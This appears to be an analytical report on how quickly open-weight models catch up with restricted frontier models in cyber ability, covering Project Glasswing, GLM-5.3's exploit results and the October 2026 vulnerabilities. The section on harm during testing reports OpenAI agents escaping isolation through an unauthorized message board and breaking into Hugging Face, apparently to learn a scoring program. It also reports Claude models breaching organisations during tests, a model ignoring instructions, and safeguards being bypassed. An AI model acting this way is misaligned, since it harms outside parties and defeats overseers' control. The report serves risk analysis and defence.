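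Some news reports went well beyond the evidence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) said that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. The joint statement mentions weaknesses but no such software. Other reports presented the NSA's warning as a response to the lattice papers, although the companies say the findings are unrelated.

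The second finding may also explain why Anthropic was so slow to deny the rumours. The NSA's warning came two days after the lattice papers, so it seems likely that Anthropic already knew of weaknesses in cryptography in use. If so, it could truthfully have said that the papers were harmless, but not that it had found nothing affecting deployed systems. Saying only that the papers were harmless might have prompted questions that the company had agreed with the government not to answer.

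Secrecy is easier to defend for these weaknesses than for the lattice result, because replacing encryption takes years and a published method could help attackers in the meantime. James Lyne, chief executive of the security research firm SANS Institute, told CNN that this private disclosure to government was how the process should work. But withholding the details makes it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems they tested, which ones withstood attack and how much effort they spent. Publishing failed attacks would help defenders choose between systems, and would help attackers much less than publishing successful ones.

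The ability may stay inside the company even after the model is released. OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. If those safeguards work, customers could use such a model for months without being able to repeat the discoveries. When outsiders gain the ability would then depend more on when someone jailbreaks the model than on when it is released.

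### Harm during testing

A model can affect other companies while it is still inside the one that built it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

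Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Safeguards that took effect only at release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm came from a test.

Anthropic had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. One of the models was for internal use only, so this is an especially clear case of harm from a model that no customer could use. According to The Straits Times, Google and Meta have also reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. By early December Anthropic had postponed training its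 next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety.

These incidents show that the dangerous period can start during testing, before a model is released. A developer has until release to prepare for misuse by customers, but to guard against accidents in testing, it has to isolate and monitor the model before the first test that gives the model tools and a possible connection to the outside world.

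### Theft and other ways out

Someone who steals a model's weights can end the internal period, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from tricking an employee to military seizure. It also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. In one of its examples, an amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have a more than 80% chance.

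The latest reporting puts the leading companies well short of the top level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. The claim comes from two anonymous people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, gave the same assessment under her own name. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

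Newmoney's *Financial Times* notes that the ratings describe how well the companies could resist an attack, and none of this shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model. Level 3 should stop ordinary criminals, so the internal period may still protect society from them, though much less from a capable state. Rosen says better security would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can see. These steps would also slow the companies' research, which gives them a reason to delay.

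A thief who wants to exploit a cryptographic weakness found by a model may need only a document that explains the method, which would be far smaller and easier to copy than a frontier model's weights. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored machines, but that would not protect a description of the attack in somebody's email, so the developer also has to guard what its models discover.

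One company's secrecy also doesn't stop another from making the same discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within a few months, and they warn in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, so their statement isn't evidence of how long a particular secret would last. But both companies had models capable of this kind of discovery before either released one, and a third company could develop such a model without stealing anything.

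## How quickly do open-weight and smaller models catch up?

If a second company develops the same ability and publishes its model's weights, the first developer's secrecy and access rules no longer keep that ability from anyone. Estimates of how long this takes range from two to ten months, mostly because people measure different things.

### Measuring a lag

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to find when a closed model first matched its score on a test. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) scores 153.5. A closed model had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score by 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

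These scores are uncertain, and the plausible ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this test, the average lag across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 is four months, compared with six months if the open model's main score has to be higher.

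Six months is probably the more accurate estimate, since a model that comes out ahead only 5% of the time is most likely the worse of the two. It also fits better with the best closed model's average lead of 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year.

A lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, therefore gives each model's lag both at release and on 3 December, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December. The lag for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, grew from 175 days to 177.

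If a new leading open-weight model appears every k days and is L days behind at release, the average lag over time is L + k/2. With L = 64 and k = 90, the average is 109 days. Epoch AI's daily averages would therefore be longer than Raschka's release-day figures even if both used the same index.

All these figures describe the past. People building defences want to know when open models will match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337. If open models take unusually long to close this gap, the published lags won't fully reflect the delay until the gap has closed.

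Catch-up time should be counted until people can download the weights, which may be well after the announcement. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news article on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that the delay between announcement and release is getting longer overall, and that the reasons are shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1.

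### The estimates

Two government bodies have run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated network attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields.

Researchers outside government have also measured cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, and The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research based on time horizons. Outside cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports how far open-weight models lag in judging furniture assembly from photographs.

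Another method divides each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model reaches each step an open model does too. The table includes this method's results for 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What the estimate compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, daily average (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
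| General index, daily average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Steps on 17 benchmarks, public questions | May 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Steps on 17 benchmarks, private questions | May 2026 | 8–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields (CAISI) | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Cyber time horizons (Lyptus Research, in The Decoder) | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber tests of models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 2025 | 6–10 months |
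| Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General index on release day, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| General index on release day, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 175 days |

### Why the same model can have four different lags

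DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lagged the frontier by very different amounts on different tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, it was about two months behind. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched a closed model released five months earlier. On AISI's simulated corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never led in cyber skills, so the lag was more than seven months. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind.

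Some of CAISI's results suggest why DeepSeek's own figures look so much better.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
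| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the closed models on the first two tests, which are public, and far behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions or fail to remove them from its training data. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more tuning.

Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-5.5 scores 96% on the science questions, so no model can be far ahead of DeepSeek there. DeepSeek is also far behind on the hacking exercises, even though they come from a public website. The private tests may therefore be harder, which would explain part of the difference. Either way, a short lag on an old public test is weak evidence that an open model has caught up.

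CAISI is part of the US government, so it might have an interest in making a Chinese model look bad. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was also more than seven months behind on the British network test.

To combine the tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, scores 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, so a lag of eight months can mean a large difference in what the two models can do.

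The lag also depends on the length of the task. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but nearly seven months behind on the simulated network, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

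Most estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time the company had the model before then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. For Claude Fable 5, the paper considers a delay of 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. Ergo matched Fable 5 after it had been out for 175 days, so on that assumption Ergo was 289 days, or more than nine months, behind the finished model.

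### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues at the analysis company SemiAnalysis make the strongest case that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, from September 2024 to May 2025. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

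This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of models and tests. On Raschka's index, the original R1 already matched o1-preview when it came out in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release. By that measure, the wait in the reasoning era was 4.3 months, slightly shorter than in the current era. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. Their tests even rank Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, although they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

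Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and the two most recent models were 64 and 175 days behind. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag rose from three months to four, and the results on the 17 benchmarks suggest the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since.

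In cyber skills, AISI found that open models' lag behind closed ones fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But the newer figure only covers closed models released by February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances AISI has seen. AISI says its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match those advances as quickly.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack and finished one attempt in ten. Its average is between those of Opus 4.6 (16 steps, February) and Mythos Preview (22 steps, April), so Kimi K3 was roughly three and a half to six months behind on this task when its weights were due in late July. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps.

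Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs, it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. An open model can therefore be a few months behind closed models at attacking a poorly defended network, while its lag at building exploits is not yet known. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

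More recent reports predict a longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because the US government has tightened rules on renting chips in Asia and American companies have made distillation harder. It cites reports that Zhipu AI has already postponed releases for lack of chips.

According to the same article, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis' main index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. This gap is compatible with Raschka's 93 days if the best closed models have improved very quickly. The gap widened partly because Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

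The lag seems to rise and fall without a clear trend. It grows when a closed developer finds a new technique, such as reasoning training, and shrinks as others learn to use it. If the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe continued, open models would catch up in only about 2.4 months in the next era, but the other evidence gives little reason to expect that.

### How followers catch up

Once a developer has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But copying still takes a lot of research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

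Followers also make their own improvements, such as DeepSeek's more efficient methods for handling long texts and for reinforcement learning. Better and more plentiful data also helps. Epoch AI finds that training data per active parameter (a parameter that the model uses for a given piece of text) has grown 3.1-fold a year in open-weight models since 2022. Training on more data can make a small model more capable, but it takes more computing power. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, partly through distillation.

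Distillation probably helps followers most, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. It also takes little text. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to another model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

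The benefit of distillation varies widely by subject. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI doubts that imitation alone can produce broad reasoning ability, which usually requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself.

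A developer that is behind can sometimes improve quickly without training a new base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu AI said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training. The two models were released about two months apart, which is less than the roughly three months Epoch AI allows for a new training run alone.

At DeepSeek, at least, increases in training compute contribute less to catching up than one might expect. In Epoch AI's data, the company used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train V3 in 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4 Pro in 2026. Its training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the world's most compute-intensive models.

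Efficiency gains must therefore explain most of the catch-up. V4 Pro matched GPT-5 on CAISI's tests, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took about seven times as much compute to train. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months later, so the compute needed to reach that level fell at a rate of about 15-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a similar yearly saving of 16-fold among followers, though a single pair of models could match that figure by luck.

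The lag also depends on whether developers that catch up are willing to release their weights. Meta released open-weight Llama models for years but kept its newer Muse Spark closed, while OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss after years of closed models. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on 3 December could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days. A few companies' release decisions can therefore change the lag considerably, even if no one's technical ability changes.

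### When does frontier ability fit on one graphics card?

Many open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary computer. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which need about 550 gigabytes of memory even at four bits each. A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes, enough for a model of roughly 35 billion parameters at the same compression.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. Its newer data are consistent with this. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level by April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. Qwen's score is for a version running on Alibaba's servers, and a model compressed to fit on a home computer usually loses some accuracy.

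Small models keep some abilities better than others. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, into models of several sizes.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
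| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest version still solves most of the easier mathematics problems but does little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same broad abilities. How soon a dangerous ability reaches home computers therefore depends on whether it is more like the easier mathematics or the science questions.

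### How fast does the price fall?

People without a suitable computer can pay someone else to run the model, and the price can drop quickly. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a 45th as much. But GLM-5.2, released four months after Opus 4.6, cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17, about 40% as much.

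Much of DeepSeek's price advantage comes from how little it charges for repeated text. An agent rereads the record of its earlier work at every step. In May, DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million tokens for text it had already processed and $1.74 for new text. At those prices, reading 100 million tokens costs $1.45 if all the text is repeated and $174 if it is all new. AISI estimates that a run of that length on its simulated network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

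Prices also include profit, so they can fall faster than computing costs. Closed models can also be cheap. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed OpenAI model with similar ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 3.2-fold yearly fall in prices for open-weight models of fixed ability, which is probably a better guide to long-term costs than a comparison with an expensive closed model.

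Lower prices let an attacker make more attempts. The $85 that paid for one run with Opus 4.5 would pay for about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra runs would help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, rather than failing at the same difficult step every time.

### Lags in biology

None of these estimates measures how long open models take to match closed ones at helping someone make a pathogen, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results. The nearest evidence is from general science tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. On that test, it had caught up with Opus 4.6, a closed model that was less than three months old.

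The lag could be longer for guiding a novice through laboratory work than for answering written questions, because guiding a novice is much harder. Specialised tools may have no lag, as with the genome models behind the phage designs, which are free to download. Small general-purpose models may take longer to become dangerous in biology than in programming, if laboratory advice depends on the kind of detailed scientific knowledge that R1's smaller versions lost.

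## What happened between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3?

The lag matters because of what attackers and defenders do during it. The best-documented example is the ability to build complete software exploits, which appeared in 2026 in a restricted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and less than five months later in a downloadable one, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Anthropic had expected the ability to spread and gave selected defenders a head start, so the case also shows roughly how much defenders can do in that time.

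### A head start for selected defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before criminals had a comparable model. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, that it restricted access because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse.

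Other closed models caught up quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. By July, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models build exploits, according to SC Media. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's strongest cyber functions to approved users. The head start would end only when a comparable model was released without effective restrictions.

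According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software by 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. For these projects, it published figures for each stage between finding a flaw and fixing it.

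| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at six independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The projects had therefore patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reports of all severities, or 6%. If both counts cover the same set of reports, maintainers had fixed 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws, which suggests that they dealt with the serious ones first.

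The Alliance also calculates that less than 1% of all the discoveries had been fixed, but this figure compares patches in open-source projects with the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software. Anthropic counts those flaws separately and gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

Finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Several maintainers told Anthropic they could not keep up, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is too low if it covers only finished patches, because it leaves out the slowest cases. Companies that fix their own code can be much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already generally available.

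In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. The low number of patches is less damning than it sounds, because the programme was only 45 days old and, by convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's owner 90 days before making it public. His complaint about trust is stronger. The outside firms confirmed that 91% of the open-source flaws they checked were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated, and Anthropic reports no similar check of the 10,000 flaws the partners found.

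### Who did not have access

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented in the first group. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview were at most 0.1% of that number.

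Some government defenders also had to wait. SC Media, citing Reuters, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began scanning government networks with Mythos shortly after Washington lifted temporary export restrictions on the model.

Organisations without access still benefited when their suppliers fixed shared software. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners' code could affect over 100 million people, so one fix could protect many users. But a partner's search of other code did not directly help a hospital with its own old booking system or a company with badly configured servers.

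If Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, as its announced two-week delay implies, the first partners had 143 days to prepare and the second group had 87. Even if the second group sent a report to an open-source project on the group's first day, the usual 90-day period would have ended after the open model came out.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. During that time, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

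Anthropic says Mythos Preview's cyber ability was unintentional, but GLM-5.3's was partly intentional, because Zhipu AI had the model practise cyber tasks. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives Zhipu AI's own scores on ExploitBench, which awards partial credit for progress towards an exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

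In July the British and American institutes had measured an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If these scores are comparable, one round of further training on an existing model closed 58% of the gap.

Zhipu AI also worked with Chinese security teams to search for flaws. It reported 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. At launch, 53 of the flaws were public, and the rest were under embargo while the company notified the projects. Some of those projects may also have been receiving reports from Anthropic.

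### How close were the two models?

Anthropic compared the models in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building exploits by itself from start to finish. Anthropic tested the models on ExploitBench, which uses the same 41 Chrome flaws as the British and American test of Kimi K3. Each model made 410 attempts, or ten per flaw if Anthropic spread them evenly, and an attempt succeeded only if it produced a complete exploit.

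Kumari (2026) gives the ExploitBench results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The table also includes an internal Anthropic test in which a model had to take full control of what a program does next.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Earlier or rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 (12.2%) | 56 of 410 (13.7%) | Not part of this comparison |
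| Anthropic's internal test, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% | 0% for GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

The difference on ExploitBench is too small to tell which model is better. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. The totals also don't show how many separate flaws each model could exploit. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could have come from exploiting five flaws on every attempt or 41 flaws about once each.

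The internal test is weaker evidence because the numbers are small. A model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero in 100 tasks about one time in eight, so the test can't show that the other open models had no ability at all. But in July, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had completed an exploit for any of the 41 Chrome flaws, which makes it likely that GLM-5.3 was a real advance among open models.

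Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock-market listing and wants regulation. A report that a free competitor is dangerous serves all three interests. But Anthropic also admitted that a free model nearly equalled one it had considered too dangerous to sell.

CAISI's independent assessment came first. On 17 September, it reported that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and about four months behind the US frontier on its combined cyber tests. That comparison included US models available only to vetted users. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 129 days before GLM-5.3's launch, so it can both be true that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed model of April and that it trailed the frontier, because closed developers had made further progress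 since then.

The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. GLM-5.3 seems to have been much further behind on complete attacks than on building exploits, which is only one part of such an attack.

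Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that use published flaws, including ExploitBench, because a model may have seen the answers. But memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results. Anthropic's researchers had it work for a day with less than an hour of human attention, and it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit.

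GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards gave little protection, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past them.

### Attacks on six Firefox releases

These tests did not show whether someone could use GLM-5.3 to attack current, well-maintained software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI on the "patch gap", the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Firefox is open-source, so outsiders can see many fixes before the next release includes them.

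GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user who visited a prepared web page could have lost files and saved passwords without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including failed experiments and building a realistic test environment, or more than $16,000 for each of the six releases. Someone copying the experiment would have to pay some of these initial costs, but each new release would then be cheap to attack. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker might struggle to build the same test environment.

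Firefox was also one of the programs that Project Glasswing had helped most. Mozilla's 271 fixes presumably made it safer, but one large search can't keep a browser safe, because developers keep changing it and publishing new fixes. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If an attack is ready within two days of a release, the attacker has about five days to use it before the next update.

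Attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, so GLM-5.3 might not have repeated its success on the seventh version.

Similar attempts against Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that a better set-up or a stronger open model would also fail.

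### The October disclosures

While Epoch AI was running its tests, a series of serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the industry began to speak of "Black October". The table is based on *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron.

| Problem | Fixed or blocked | Attacks known by early November |
|---|---|---|
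| Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| Flaw in Brotli, Google's data-compression software | 21 October | CISA lists it as exploited, but few details are public |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| Flaw with the maximum severity score in GitLab, a platform for developing software | 21 October | None reported |
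| Compromised keys at eMudhra, a company that certifies websites | 17 October | No confirmed malicious use |

AI's role is clearest in the discovery of the PHP flaws. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports OpenAI's statement that a researcher found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the security company Wiz independently found both. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing WIRED, reports that researchers at the AI company Calif had found the flaws and built exploits by early August, using OpenAI's models and their own expertise. GLM-5.3 came out on 14 August, so it can't have been responsible for Calif's discovery.

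Sundararajan's *Black October* traces the idea that such attacks were possible back to 2004. In 2024, researchers identified some of the underlying problems but judged them too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that the bug had remained because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". AI therefore seems to have mattered most in turning a known weakness into a usable exploit, which is also where Mythos Preview had stood out in April.

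It is much less clear whether AI helped the attackers. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the official announcement, and does not know how the attacker got this information. Sundararajan says someone had leaked the details well before the patch. The researchers who reported the takeover of the 24 firewalls found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

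An exploit built for one server rarely works on another, so Hacktron also tested whether models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Frontier models did this within hours. None of the open models Hacktron tested managed it, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. This is some evidence that open models were not behind most of the attacks, but a criminal with a better set-up might have succeeded with one.

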